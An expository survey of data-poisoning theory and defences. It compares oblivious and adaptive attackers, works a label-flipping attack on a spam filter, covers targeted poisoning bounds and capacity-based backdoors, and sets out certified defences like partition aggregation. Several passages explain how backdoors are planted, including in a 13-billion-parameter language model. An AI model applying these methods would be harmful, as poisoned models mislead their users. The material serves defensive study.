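Because of the dependence on ε, very reliable guarantees carry especially large overhead. The usual way to make a learner more reliable is to train several models on separate pieces of the data and keep the one that does best on a held-out piece. Blanc, Huang and colleagues show that this can fail under nasty noise, because an attacker who sees the whole dataset can coordinate the corruption of the training pieces with that of the held-out piece. They give a more careful procedure that works, with overhead that grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure.

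### Tasks where sight is expensive

Blanc and Valiant prove that some increase in sample size is unavoidable, using support-size estimation, which means estimating how many different items a source contains. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a vendor's pool holds a million distinct documents or far fewer, and can only draw documents at random. On the order of a thousand draws are enough, because a small pool soon produces repeats. An oblivious attacker who can remove half the pool only makes repeats somewhat more common, and the test can allow for that. An adaptive attacker who can remove half the draws sees which ones are repeats and deletes them. The buyer then needs on the order of a million draws, roughly the square of the original number. If n samples are enough against an oblivious attacker, the worst-case number needed against an adaptive one therefore lies between n² and n⁴.

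The gap is smaller, but still large, in Gaussian mean testing, where the task is to decide whether the mean vector of p noisy measurements is zero or has shifted by a distance α in an unknown direction. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) shows that, up to logarithmic factors, a test that withstands the adaptive attacker needs the larger of √p/α² and pη²/α⁴ samples. When α and η are both near 1/√p, this is p² samples, while p^1.5 are enough against the oblivious attacker. In that range, a problem that takes n samples against the oblivious attacker takes about n^(4/3) against the adaptive one. With 10,000 measurements, that is a hundred million samples instead of a million.

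The gap remains even if the adaptive attacker can only add data, so it comes from seeing the data rather than from being able to delete it. The gap seems to disappear for polynomial-time algorithms, because Canonne and colleagues give strong evidence that these need the larger sample against either attacker. They also expect no gap in classification, where empirical risk minimisation already works under nasty noise.

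Feature selection is one task where seeing the data helps an attacker. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) studies Lasso, a regression method that keeps only the features that seem to matter. In a dataset with many features, some irrelevant one will correlate with the outcome by chance, and a few planted rows can push it into the model. An adaptive attacker, who sees the data, can search for that feature, while an oblivious attacker, who knows only the distribution, has to guess. In an experiment with 300 rows and 500,000 features, the oblivious attacker needed significantly more planted rows. On two noisy genetic datasets, even seeing half the rows did not reveal the feature easiest to push into the model, but on images of handwritten digits, seeing a much smaller share was enough to help. Blanc, Lange and colleagues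 point out that Lasso would withstand the adaptive attacker if it ran on a subsample of a large enough dataset.

The gap can be infinite over infinite domains. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) constructed a family of distributions that a learner can estimate when an oblivious attacker adds data, but not when an adaptive attacker does, however much data the learner has. This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's theorem, whose bound grows with ln d and so is infinite for an infinite domain. The family is contrived, and stored data always has a finite number of possible values.

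Testing between two fully specified distributions is the other extreme. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, prove that seeing the data then helps the attacker no more than a slightly larger budget would, such as 5.05 per cent instead of 5, if the defender can enlarge the sample by a constant factor. Letting the attacker replace examples instead of only adding them helps at most as much as doubling the budget. Underestimating the budget can do far more harm. For some pairs of distributions, a test designed for slightly too little corruption does no better than guessing, however much data it gets. In such a case, the defender should worry more about how much the attacker can corrupt than about what the attacker has seen.

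Deng et al. and Canonne et al. both suggest keeping training data secret as a defence, but Blanc and Valiant conclude from their theorem that private data is not much more robust than public data. The two views differ mainly in what they assume about the supply of data. Secrecy saves at most a polynomial factor in sample size, which matters little to someone who can collect more examples but a great deal to a hospital with 300 patients. The defender also has to hide the examples themselves, since an oblivious attacker already knows the algorithm and the distribution.

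### Who picks the corrupted examples

Blanc and Valiant's theorem shows that Huber's model, malicious noise and adaptive additive contamination are equivalent, up to the larger sample that subsampling requires, because they differ only in what the attacker sees. Nasty noise differs from malicious noise both in what the attacker sees and in letting the attacker choose which clean examples to remove. Blanc, Huang and colleagues found that how much this choice helps the attacker against efficient algorithms depends on what the learner may assume about the inputs.

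If the learner must work for every input distribution, the malicious and nasty noise models are equivalent. A learner that tolerates malicious noise can handle the bad examples that a nasty attacker adds. The attacker's deletions change the input distribution of the clean examples, but the learner works for that distribution too. Subsampling handles the attacker's ability to see the data.

An efficient algorithm that achieves error ε under malicious noise can be converted into one that achieves about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. The error can rise despite the equivalence because the converted algorithm may be wrong on everything the attacker deleted. At η = 5 per cent, an algorithm with the lowest possible error under malicious noise converts into one with roughly the lowest possible error under nasty noise, about 10 per cent.

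The equivalence does not hold when the learner relies on a particular input distribution. For any ratio r, however large, there is a concept class that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately with malicious noise at some rate η, but on which no efficient algorithm can reach even 51 per cent accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r. This result assumes that one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography does. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

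The construction hides a secret key in the labels of some inputs, and the key determines the labels of the others. A malicious attacker cannot remove the clean example that reveals a key bit. It can only add a copy with the opposite label, and the learner can tell from the contradiction that the bit has been tampered with. A nasty attacker can replace the clean example and so flip the bit undetected. Blanc, Huang and colleagues encode the key so that it contains few 1s and can be recovered even when many bits are erased. The nasty attacker changes every 1 to a 0, leaving the learner with a string of 0s that reveals nothing about the key.

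This class is artificial, and the gap disappears if running time is unlimited. Blanc, Huang and colleagues also identify a common type of algorithm for which the gap is small, namely those that ignore contradictory examples. Adding the same input twice, once with each label, never changes the output of such an algorithm. Empirical risk minimisation has this property because every rule gets exactly one of the two labels wrong. Logistic regression does not, because the pair pulls its prediction for that input towards 50 per cent.

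If an algorithm ignores contradictory examples, a malicious attacker can effectively delete a clean example by adding a copy with the opposite label. Replacing an example then takes two corruptions, one to cancel it and one to add the substitute. An efficient algorithm of this type that tolerates 10 per cent malicious noise can therefore be converted into one that tolerates just under 5 per cent nasty noise. If one-way functions exist, no general conversion can improve on this factor of two.

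### When the simpler model will do

A designer can treat even an attacker who has read every example as oblivious if the algorithm uses the data only through averages or is a classifier that minimises empirical risk. Other algorithms need either a proof against adaptive attackers or far more data than they train on. The adaptive model is the safer choice for feature selection, duplicate counts and statistical tests on small samples, because their results can depend on coincidences in a particular dataset.

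When the attacker can choose which examples to replace, a guarantee for malicious noise is still useful if it holds for every input distribution and the application can tolerate roughly η more error, where η is the noise rate. If the guarantee assumes a particular distribution, such as Gaussian features, the designer should check that the algorithm ignores contradictory examples and then halve the noise rate stated in the guarantee. If the algorithm does not ignore them, the designer needs a guarantee for nasty noise.

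Anyone borrowing a guarantee should also check what "oblivious" means in the source paper. In robust regression it can mean that the corruption does not depend on the inputs, as in two of the models that *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) discusses. An attacker limited in this way is much weaker than one who picks targets carefully but has not seen the sample.

Random noise is not equivalent to any of these adversarial models. Even an oblivious attacker can keep a deterministic learner's error from falling below the agnostic floor of 2η, which random label flips cannot do. Subsampling does not remove that floor, because the attack does not depend on seeing the data. Random and adversarial corruption also differ in their effect on estimates of an average. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) compares how far corrupting a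 share η of the data can move an estimate with p coordinates. Randomly resampling that share moves the ordinary average by an amount of order √(ηp/n), which shrinks to zero as the sample size n grows. An adaptive attacker can move any good estimate by an amount of order η, however much data there is.

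## How a guarantee for random noise fails against a deliberate attacker

A learner that assumes random label flips can pick the wrong rule when an attacker chooses which labels to flip, even if the share of wrong labels is exactly what the learner expected. An example with two spam filters shows how this happens and which defences also fail.

### The same number of flips, placed differently

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and fake invoices, which are all spam, make up 15 per cent of all mail. The filter h* labels every message correctly. A second, lenient filter differs from h* only in letting every fake invoice through, so its true error is 15 per cent. The learner must choose between them using a training sample in which 10 per cent of the labels are wrong.

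If the wrong labels are random flips, the learner picks h*, because h* disagrees with 10 per cent of the labels and the lenient filter disagrees with 22 per cent. That 22 per cent consists of the fake invoices that kept their correct labels (13.5 per cent of all mail) and the flipped labels on everything else (8.5 per cent).

Now suppose an attacker flips the same number of labels, but only on fake invoices, marking two thirds of them as legitimate. The correct filter still disagrees with 10 per cent of the labels. The lenient filter disagrees only with the third of the invoices still labelled "spam", which is 5 per cent of all mail. ERM therefore picks the lenient filter, however much mail it trains on.

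### Why correcting for the noise does not help

A learner that knows the noise rate η can turn the identity for random noise around to estimate the true error of each filter:

estimated true error = (observed error − η) / (1 − 2η).

With η = 10 per cent, the estimate is 0 for h* and (5 − 10) / 0.8 = −6.25 per cent for the lenient filter. This correction never changes the order of the filters.

Class-conditional correction can change the order because it treats errors on spam and legitimate mail differently. The attacker has mislabelled 20 per cent of the spam and none of the legitimate mail, so ρ₊ = 0.2 and ρ₋ = 0. The corrected loss for a message labelled "spam" is then 1.25 if the filter disagrees with the label and −0.25 if it agrees. For a message labelled "legitimate", the corresponding losses are 1 and 0.

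| Mail | Share of all mail | Loss of h* | Loss of the lenient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, labelled legitimate | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Other spam, labelled spam | 35% | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Fake invoices, labelled legitimate | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Fake invoices, labelled spam | 5% | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Estimated true error | | 0 | −2.5% |

The lenient filter still does better, but by a smaller margin. If 20 per cent of the spam labels had instead been flipped at random, the same calculation would have given the filter's true error of 15 per cent.

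This loss follows a general method that *L_DMI* (2019) credits to Natarajan and colleagues. Patrini and colleagues later adapted it to neural networks. In their forward correction, the network predicts the probability p that a message is really spam, and the learner converts p into the probability that the message is labelled "spam", here 0.8p, before comparing it with the data. Only a third of the fake invoices carry that label, so the best fit is 0.8p = 1/3, or p = 0.42, and the network classifies a fake invoice as probably legitimate. The correction makes the attack slightly harder, because the attacker has to mislabel more than 60 per cent of the invoices instead of more than half.

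Both corrections rely on the noise transition matrix, a table of how often each true label turns into each observed label. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) says these methods promise to recover the best possible classifier from noisy labels, given an accurate matrix. In the example the matrix is exactly right, but random flips of 20 per cent of the spam would produce the same matrix, so a better estimate could not reveal the attack.

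An audit can reveal the attack only by comparing error rates for different types of message within each class. If an auditor relabels 1,000 random messages, about 100 turn out to be mislabeled under either random flips or the attack, all of them spam marked as legitimate. Random flips would mislabel about 30 of the 150 fake invoices in the audit, whereas under the attack all 100 mislabeled messages are fake invoices.

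### The warning in a negative error rate

A filter's true error cannot be negative, so an estimate of −6.25 per cent must come from chance or a wrong noise model. On 10,000 held-out messages, chance moves the observed error by only about 0.3 percentage points, so when the observed error is five points below the supposed noise rate, the noise model is wrong. With the true flip rates, both corrections estimate the error of h* as exactly 0, whichever labels are flipped, so any filter that beats h* must have a negative estimate.

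This warning may not appear in two common situations. First, some defenders don't know the noise rate and estimate it as the lowest observed error. Here they would set η to 5 per cent, which gives a believable error estimate of 0 for the lenient filter and 5.6 per cent for h*. Second, the warning can be absent when no candidate is perfect. Suppose both filters also misclassify another 8 per cent of mail, all of it correctly labelled. The observed error rises to 18 per cent for h* and 13 per cent for the lenient filter, and the corrected estimates rise to 10 and 3.75 per cent. Both estimates look plausible, and the lenient filter wins, although its true error is 23 per cent and that of h* is 8 per cent.

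### How large a group the attacker can take

If the targeted group makes up a share g of the data and the attacker mislabels a share η of the data, all of it inside that group, h* has an observed error of η and the lenient filter has g − η. The lenient filter has the lower observed error whenever g is less than 2η, that is, when more than half of the group is mislabelled. With 10 per cent of the labels, the attacker can cause this for any group smaller than 20 per cent of the data. For the 15 per cent group in the example, slightly more than 7.5 per cent of the labels would have been enough.

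This limit is the 2η error floor for agnostic noise, which the newsletter attack reached by splitting the labels evenly. A defender who assumed agnostic noise would have expected a true error of up to 20 per cent, and the lenient filter's error was 15 per cent. Only the guarantee for random noise, that the error shrinks to zero, failed.

Massart noise also requires each message to have less than a one-half chance of being mislabelled. Suppose fake invoices make up 25 per cent of all mail and the attacker mislabels 40 per cent of them, which again comes to 10 per cent of all labels. The correct filter, h*, then has a lower observed error than the lenient filter, 10 per cent against 15. The attacker chose these flips as deliberately as before, but most labels on every kind of message are still right.

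That argument assumes that each message has one correct label. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) proves that without this assumption, noise can change the best answer even if annotators usually report the true label. If 60 per cent of readers would call a message spam, and annotators overlook 40 per cent of spam but never mislabel legitimate mail, only 36 per cent of the message's labels will be "spam". Class-conditional correction repairs this kind of error because the error doesn't depend on who receives which message.

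With more than two classes, an ideal classifier stays accurate as long as the true label remains the most common one. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, show that with ten classes it can tolerate uniformly random flips until 90 per cent of the labels are wrong, because the wrong labels are spread over nine classes. If all the flips in a class go to one wrong class, the limit drops to 50 per cent. An attacker can always send them to one class, so a test with random flips on a ten-class benchmark makes a learner look much safer than it is.

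### Random and chosen flips on neural networks

*BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct comparison. It trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after flipping equal shares of the labels either at random or by design. To choose the designed flips, it trained a network on the clean data and recorded, over 120 passes, how badly each wrong label would fit each image. It then gave the worst-fitting labels to the images where the misfit was greatest. The wrong labels formed clusters far from the boundaries between classes, much as in the fake-invoice attack. The table gives the highest test accuracy during training, in per cent.

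| Training method | 20% random | 20% chosen | 40% random | 40% chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.2 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 58.8 |
| T-Revision, which uses a transition matrix | 89.8 | 77.0 | 86.8 | 57.2 |
| DivideMix, which separates examples by loss | 96.2 | 84.8 | 95.1 | 58.4 |
| ProMix, which selects clean examples | 97.4 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 48.4 |
| Robust DivideMix, built for chosen flips | 95.5 | 92.1 | 94.8 | 86.7 |

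DivideMix gains 15 points over standard training when 40 per cent of labels are flipped at random, but nothing when an attacker chooses the flips. ProMix does worse than no defence against the chosen flips. DivideMix treats examples that the network fits poorly as mislabelled, which works when networks learn correct labels first, but with the chosen flips the network learned the wrong labels first. Zhang and colleagues built Robust DivideMix on the observation that, early in training, a small adversarial change to the labels raises the loss more for wrong labels than for correct ones. Robust DivideMix recovers most of the accuracy lost to 40 per cent chosen flips, but it has no proven guarantee, and an attacker who knows about it could look for other flips.

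Few attackers can flip 40 per cent of a dataset's labels, so results for smaller budgets are more informative. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) compares chosen and random flips at equal budgets from 5 per cent upwards, on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Chosen flips generally did more damage, including to a two-layer network and to systems that combined their workers' updates with a median or a trimmed mean to limit the influence of outliers. For a fixed number of flips, an attacker who could pick them from a larger pool usually did more harm, which supports considering how flips are chosen separately from how many there are. However, this attacker reads the model's parameters and chooses new flips in every round of training, so it has more power than someone who poisons a stored dataset once.

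Concentrated label flips can do great harm with far fewer wrong labels than random flips. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested KNN-RAD, a method that repairs labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours. They used Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training images in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and measured accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst. With 30 per cent of all labels flipped at random, that accuracy was 68.9 per cent. They then flipped labels only in the two exceptional groups, landbirds over water and waterbirds over land, which together contain 240 images. Worst-group accuracy was 88.1 per cent with 10 per cent of these labels flipped, but 7.5 per cent with 60 per cent flipped, which is about 144 labels, or 3 per cent of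 the full set. Once most of an image's neighbours have wrong labels, the repair can spread the error.

An attack may not need to mislabel a majority of the group. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car", 0.5 per cent of the training set, made a vehicle classifier mistake 95.7 per cent of trucks for cars. Trucks were about 3 per cent of the data, so the attacker had mislabelled only about a sixth of them. The one-half threshold holds for a learner that has enough data and finds the rule with the lowest observed error, which may not be true of a network trained on fewer than 300 trucks. The paper does not compare the attack with random flips, but at the same rate they would have mislabelled one or two trucks.

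A "label flipping" test can flip labels at random or choose the flips to cause harm. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusager, 2026) uses the name for an attack that gives randomly chosen examples random wrong labels. With 20 per cent of MNIST labels flipped, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost only 0.75 points of accuracy. This is good evidence that the forest tolerates careless annotators, but little evidence of how it would perform against a deliberate attacker.

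### When noise-robust training helps

Noise-robust training works well when errors are scattered and the true label stays the most common one on every kind of input. If 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels are random flips, the true class keeps 40 per cent of the labels and each wrong class gets under 7 per cent. A model trained on labels this noisy reached 83.17 per cent accuracy with a loss from *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025). Such losses need no transition matrix. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) showed that mean absolute error tolerates uniform flips because its losses over all possible labels of an example add up to a constant. The flips therefore shrink the differences in expected loss between classifiers but don't change their ranking.

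Loss correction is less useful on large networks, even against random flips. Feng and colleagues gave forward correction the true transition matrix and found that accuracy rose early, then fell to the level of uncorrected training as the network memorised individual wrong labels. With 50 per cent random flips on CIFAR-10, forward correction reached 79.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.4 per cent for uncorrected training. Starting from a pretrained network and blending pairs of training images raised forward correction's accuracy to 88.8 per cent. Backward correction, the negative-loss version in the worked example, is even harder to train with, because its loss has no lower bound.

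Honest mistakes can also break these methods. *Noisy Ostracods* (2024) presents a dataset of small crustaceans that are hard to tell apart. Correction did poorly on it even when the transition matrix came from a manual check of the labels, which suggests that errors depended on the specimen as well as the species. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) found that methods that use high loss to detect wrong labels fail when the wrong label is plausible for a degraded image, because networks then fit wrong labels as easily as right ones. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested ten methods on tissue images. All performed well with 20 per cent random flips, and most still did reasonably well when the same share of errors depended on the image. All ten failed when image-dependent errors reached 90 per cent.

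DivideMix gives a modest but useful benefit on real web labels. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs labelled from the internet, Feng and colleagues list its accuracy as 74.76 per cent, against 69.03 for standard training and 69.84 for forward correction. A team with careless annotators has good reason to use such a method.

A small set of trusted labels is a better starting point against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, provided the set covers the groups the attacker might target. Jo and colleagues used 1,199 validation images with correct labels and known groups to give more weight to training images that resembled the exceptional groups. When 60 per cent of those groups' training labels were flipped, their method had 78.3 per cent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 7.5 per cent for KNN-RAD. They do not establish what happens when the trusted set is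 missing a group.

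## Deciding what the guarantee must cover: average error, chosen targets or hidden triggers

Even the guarantees for nasty noise, the strongest of the standard models, limit only average error. An attacker who cares about a few particular messages can often succeed without violating those guarantees.

### What an average leaves out

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter language model by poisoning 0.00016 per cent of its training data. If an attacker poisoned the same share of a filter's training data, ERM under nasty noise would keep the filter's true error to at most twice that share (2η), or about three messages in a million.

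A limit on average error protects small groups of messages less than large ones. If a group makes up a share g of all mail and the average error is at most ε, the error within the group is at most ε/g. When ε is about three in a million, a bank that sends one message in 10,000 can lose up to about 3 per cent of its mail. For a sender of one message in a million, the limit exceeds 100 per cent, so the filter may block everything they send.

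With a backdoor, g is zero. The attacker trains the filter to deliver any message containing a certain meaningless string. No real sender uses the string, so the filter can deliver every message that contains it and still have a true error of zero. The spam that later exploits the backdoor doesn't violate the guarantee, because the guarantee covers only mail drawn from the original distribution D. Replacing nasty noise with a harsher corruption model would not help.

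Accuracy tests on clean data are also unlikely to reveal the attack. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a classifier simple enough to solve exactly, trained on two overlapping clouds of points. The attacker shifts a share π of one cloud's points by a trigger and gives them the other cloud's label. To first order in π, the classifier loses as much accuracy on one class as it gains on the other, so its overall accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π². At π = 1 per cent, the change is on the order of one input in 10,000.

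The same analysis shows that an attacker can poison fewer examples by using a stronger trigger. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong if the classifier's features are fixed, but only about three times as strong if the classifier learns its features, as modern networks do. The theory assumes that the learned feature aligns perfectly with the trigger, but attacks on networks trained on three image datasets also required weaker triggers when the networks learned their features.

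### When the attacker knows the target

In the usual definition of error, the adversary corrupts the training data before the test email is drawn. In the theory of targeted poisoning, the adversary sees the test email first, then replaces up to a share η of the training data to make the learner fail on that email. It may corrupt the data differently for each email, and the learner's error is the share of emails on which some permitted corruption succeeds.

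In the newsletter attack, the adversary gains by seeing the test email before choosing what to corrupt. Suppose d newsletters each make up 2η of all mail, and the concept class contains a rule for every way of labelling them, which is possible for a class of VC dimension d. The adversary has enough budget to split the labels evenly on one newsletter. If it must choose that newsletter before seeing the test email, only that one is at risk. If it sees the email first, it can always attack the matching newsletter, so all d are at risk, or 2dη of all mail. A learner that guesses on these newsletters gets half of them wrong, for an error of dη.

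*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that in the realizable case, where the class contains a perfect rule, the lowest achievable error for every nontrivial class is dη, up to a constant factor. More data does not reduce this error.

The learner that achieves this error splits the sample into about 7ηn parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Changing ηn examples affects at most a seventh of the models, so the attack can succeed only on emails that more than a third of the models would have got wrong without it. Each model trains on about 1/(7η) examples and so has an average error of order dη. The share of such emails is therefore also of order dη.

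For a filter that weighs 1,000 features, d is 1,001. If an attacker corrupts 0.01 per cent of the data (η), the average error can stay below 0.02 per cent, but dη is about 10 per cent. The attacker can do hundreds of times more damage with the same amount of corrupted data by choosing a target first.

The best possible guarantee is weaker when no rule in the class is perfect on the clean data. This is called the agnostic case, which is different from agnostic noise. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the lowest achievable excess error, meaning error beyond that of the best rule in the class, is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. In the filter example, √(dη) is about 32 per cent.

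Only a learner that makes random choices can achieve this. Suppose exactly half of readers call a newsletter spam. A deterministic filter trained on 10,000 of their verdicts follows the majority, which usually wins by a small margin. An attacker who knows the next reader's verdict can make the filter predict the opposite about 98 per cent of the time by changing at most 100 labels, although the best rule is wrong only half the time.

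A randomised filter can avoid this tipping point. Its probability of predicting "spam" rises gradually as the share of "spam" verdicts goes from ½ − w to ½ + w. An attacker who moves that share by η now changes the prediction with a probability of order η/w. However, the filter sometimes goes against a clear majority, which adds an error of order w. The two effects balance when w is √η, which gives an excess error of order √η. With d such newsletters, each supplies 1/d of the sample, so an attacker who concentrates all the corruption on one of them controls a share dη of its labels. Replacing η with dη gives an excess error of order √(dη).

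For the general case, Chornomaz and colleagues use a learner that picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's training error rises. They also show that any such guarantee can hold even if the attacker sees the random bits before corrupting the data. The distribution is already fixed by then, so the attacker cannot place it at a point where a small change would alter the outcome.

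These bounds don't help with large networks, because their VC dimension grows at least in proportion to their number of weights. With 13 billion weights and a poisoned share of 0.00016 per cent, dη is about 21,000 and √(dη) about 144. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so bounds this large guarantee nothing. At that share, the realizable bound exceeds 1 once d passes roughly 625,000. The matching lower bounds don't prove that every large network is this vulnerable, since they apply to the worst distribution for the class. Real text or mail may be much easier to defend.

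### Why a backdoor needs spare capacity

The targeted bounds also assume that the test email comes from D, so they do not cover messages with a trigger. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies triggers. The attacker takes spam, adds a mark that does not change its true label, labels it "not spam" and puts it in the training set. The attack succeeds if the learner classifies clean mail well but lets marked spam through.

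Whether this is possible depends on the class's memorization capacity, which measures how much a learner can memorise on top of its real task. A class has a capacity of at least k if there are k separate sets of inputs that its rules can label in every combination while still agreeing with the true rule on all mail drawn from D. The capacity is never larger than the VC dimension, and it can be zero even when the VC dimension is large.

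A linear filter might give a weight to each of 1,000 words, ten of which never occur in real mail. Clean data doesn't constrain those ten weights. An attacker can add spam containing one of the words, labelled "not spam", and ERM will fit these examples by giving the word a large weight towards "not spam". The filter treats ordinary mail exactly as before. In general, if the data occupy only s of a linear classifier's d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s.

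If the attacker's marks can reach even one such free set, a backdoor exists. How many poisoned examples suffice depends on the VC dimension and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share can shrink towards zero as the dataset grows.

Spare capacity is also necessary for a backdoor. If the capacity is zero, any rule that misclassifies the marked spam must also misclassify some ordinary mail, and a large enough clean sample will include some of that mail. The capacity is zero for halfspaces through the origin when the data fill a solid region in every direction, because any tilt of the boundary changes the label of some real inputs. The theorem does not exclude a backdoor that slightly lowers clean accuracy, because Manoj and Blum count an attack as successful only if some rule fits both the clean and the poisoned examples perfectly.

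The attacker may need far fewer examples than this general theorem suggests. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single example can be enough, even if the attacker knows only general facts such as the size of the training set, the range of the inputs and the training settings. In a linear model, if the clean data do not vary in the direction of the poisoned example, the poisoned and clean models give identical outputs on all clean data. However, the example may have to be extremely large, and the proof doesn't cover whether an outlier filter would remove it.

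A defender can reduce a classifier's spare capacity by requiring more than correct answers on the training data. Suppose every clean example lies at least a distance γ from the boundary, and the attacker's marks move an input by no more than γ. Manoj and Blum show that a linear classifier required to keep this margin cannot fit a sufficiently poisoned training set perfectly, so a failure to fit is a warning sign of poisoning. A related test trains the classifier to give the right answer under every mark the attacker might use. The defender has to know the set of possible marks, which is realistic for small changes to an image but less so for arbitrary phrases in a document.

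### Certifying that one prediction is correct

A defender who cannot limit the share of inputs at risk may still be able to identify some predictions as safe. Balcan and colleagues define a robustly reliable learner as one that reports a share of the data with each prediction. The prediction is correct if the attacker has corrupted no more than that share and the concept class contains the true rule.

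For each message, the learner finds the best-fitting rule for each possible label. Suppose the best rule that calls the message legitimate disagrees with 3 training examples, and the best rule that calls it spam disagrees with 120. If the message were really spam, the true rule would disagree with at least 120 examples, all of which the attacker must have corrupted. So the learner can answer "legitimate" and guarantee that answer against up to 119 corruptions. If the two counts are close together and small, the learner can guarantee very little and in effect abstains. No other learner can safely be confident about more messages.

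The guarantee holds for any message, including one with a trigger. In the example of the unused word, suppose the attacker has planted 50 poisoned messages. The learner may classify triggered spam as legitimate, but the clean rule labels it spam and disagrees with the training data only on those 50 messages. The learner can therefore certify its answer against at most 49 corruptions, and a defender who requires protection against 100 will not accept it.

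This method also fails for flexible classes. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, note that the learner has to abstain if two rules fit the training data perfectly but disagree about a message, and a large network can usually fit either label. The general algorithm also has to retrain the classifier for every test message. They add a measure of complexity, such as how often a rule switches between labels along a line. The learner then guarantees its answer if the attacker stayed within budget and the true rule is simpler than a stated level. They give fast algorithms for some special cases. The defender must assume that the true rule is simple, and may be wrong about that even though an attacker cannot make the assumption false.

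### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The split-and-vote method behind the dη bound also works as a practical defence, with no assumption about the VC dimension or the true rule. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training example to one of k parts using a fixed function of its content, trains a separate network on each part, and returns the class with the most votes.

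Adding or removing one training example affects one part, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and on some message 600 models vote "spam", 399 vote "legitimate" and one votes for a third class, "newsletter", so "spam" leads by 201. An attacker who adds 100 poisoned examples, each to a different part, can at worst move 100 votes from "spam" to "legitimate", and "spam" still wins by 500 to 499. The lead therefore certifies the prediction against 100 added examples. It covers only 50 replaced examples, because the original and its replacement may belong to different parts. To use the certificate, the defender must count the attacker's changes as individual additions and removals.

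This certificate guarantees stability, meaning that the attack has not changed the answer. The answer may still be wrong, because clean data might have produced the same one. As Balcan and colleagues observe, a learner that ignores its data and always predicts the same label is perfectly stable.

The drawback is that each of the 1,000 models sees only a thousandth of the data. The table shows results from Levine and Feizi on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of changes that the defence tolerates on at least half of the test images while still classifying them correctly.

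| Dataset and permitted attack | Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, images added or removed | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, images added or removed | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, images added or removed | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, images added or removed | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, images added or removed | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| CIFAR-10, labels flipped | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

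MNIST's digits are easy enough to learn from 50 images or fewer, but CIFAR-10's photographs are not. Beyond a certain point, splitting CIFAR-10 makes the individual models so inaccurate that their votes spread across classes and the winning class's lead shrinks. The last row shows how much a milder corruption model can help. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can learn its features from all 50,000 images without their labels, and then needs only a few labels of its own.

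Later work partly reduces this drawback. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains each model on several small parts combined, so the models' training sets overlap. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the pessimistic assumption that one flipped label can change any model's vote. It calculates how many flips each model can withstand, and finds that a few robust models can give stronger guarantees than very many weak ones. The exact calculation applies only to very wide networks and to attacks on labels.

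Such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the best learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, a dataset of N examples can withstand only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, splitting and voting is already optimal up to a constant factor, provided the individual models learn from as few examples as possible.

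### Certificates for language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token influences those after it. A certificate for one token is therefore no use if the attacker can change an earlier one. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, gave the first certificates for generated text and distinguished two guarantees. Stability means that the attacker cannot change any token of the answer. Most changes of wording are harmless, however, and validity means only that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful answer, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

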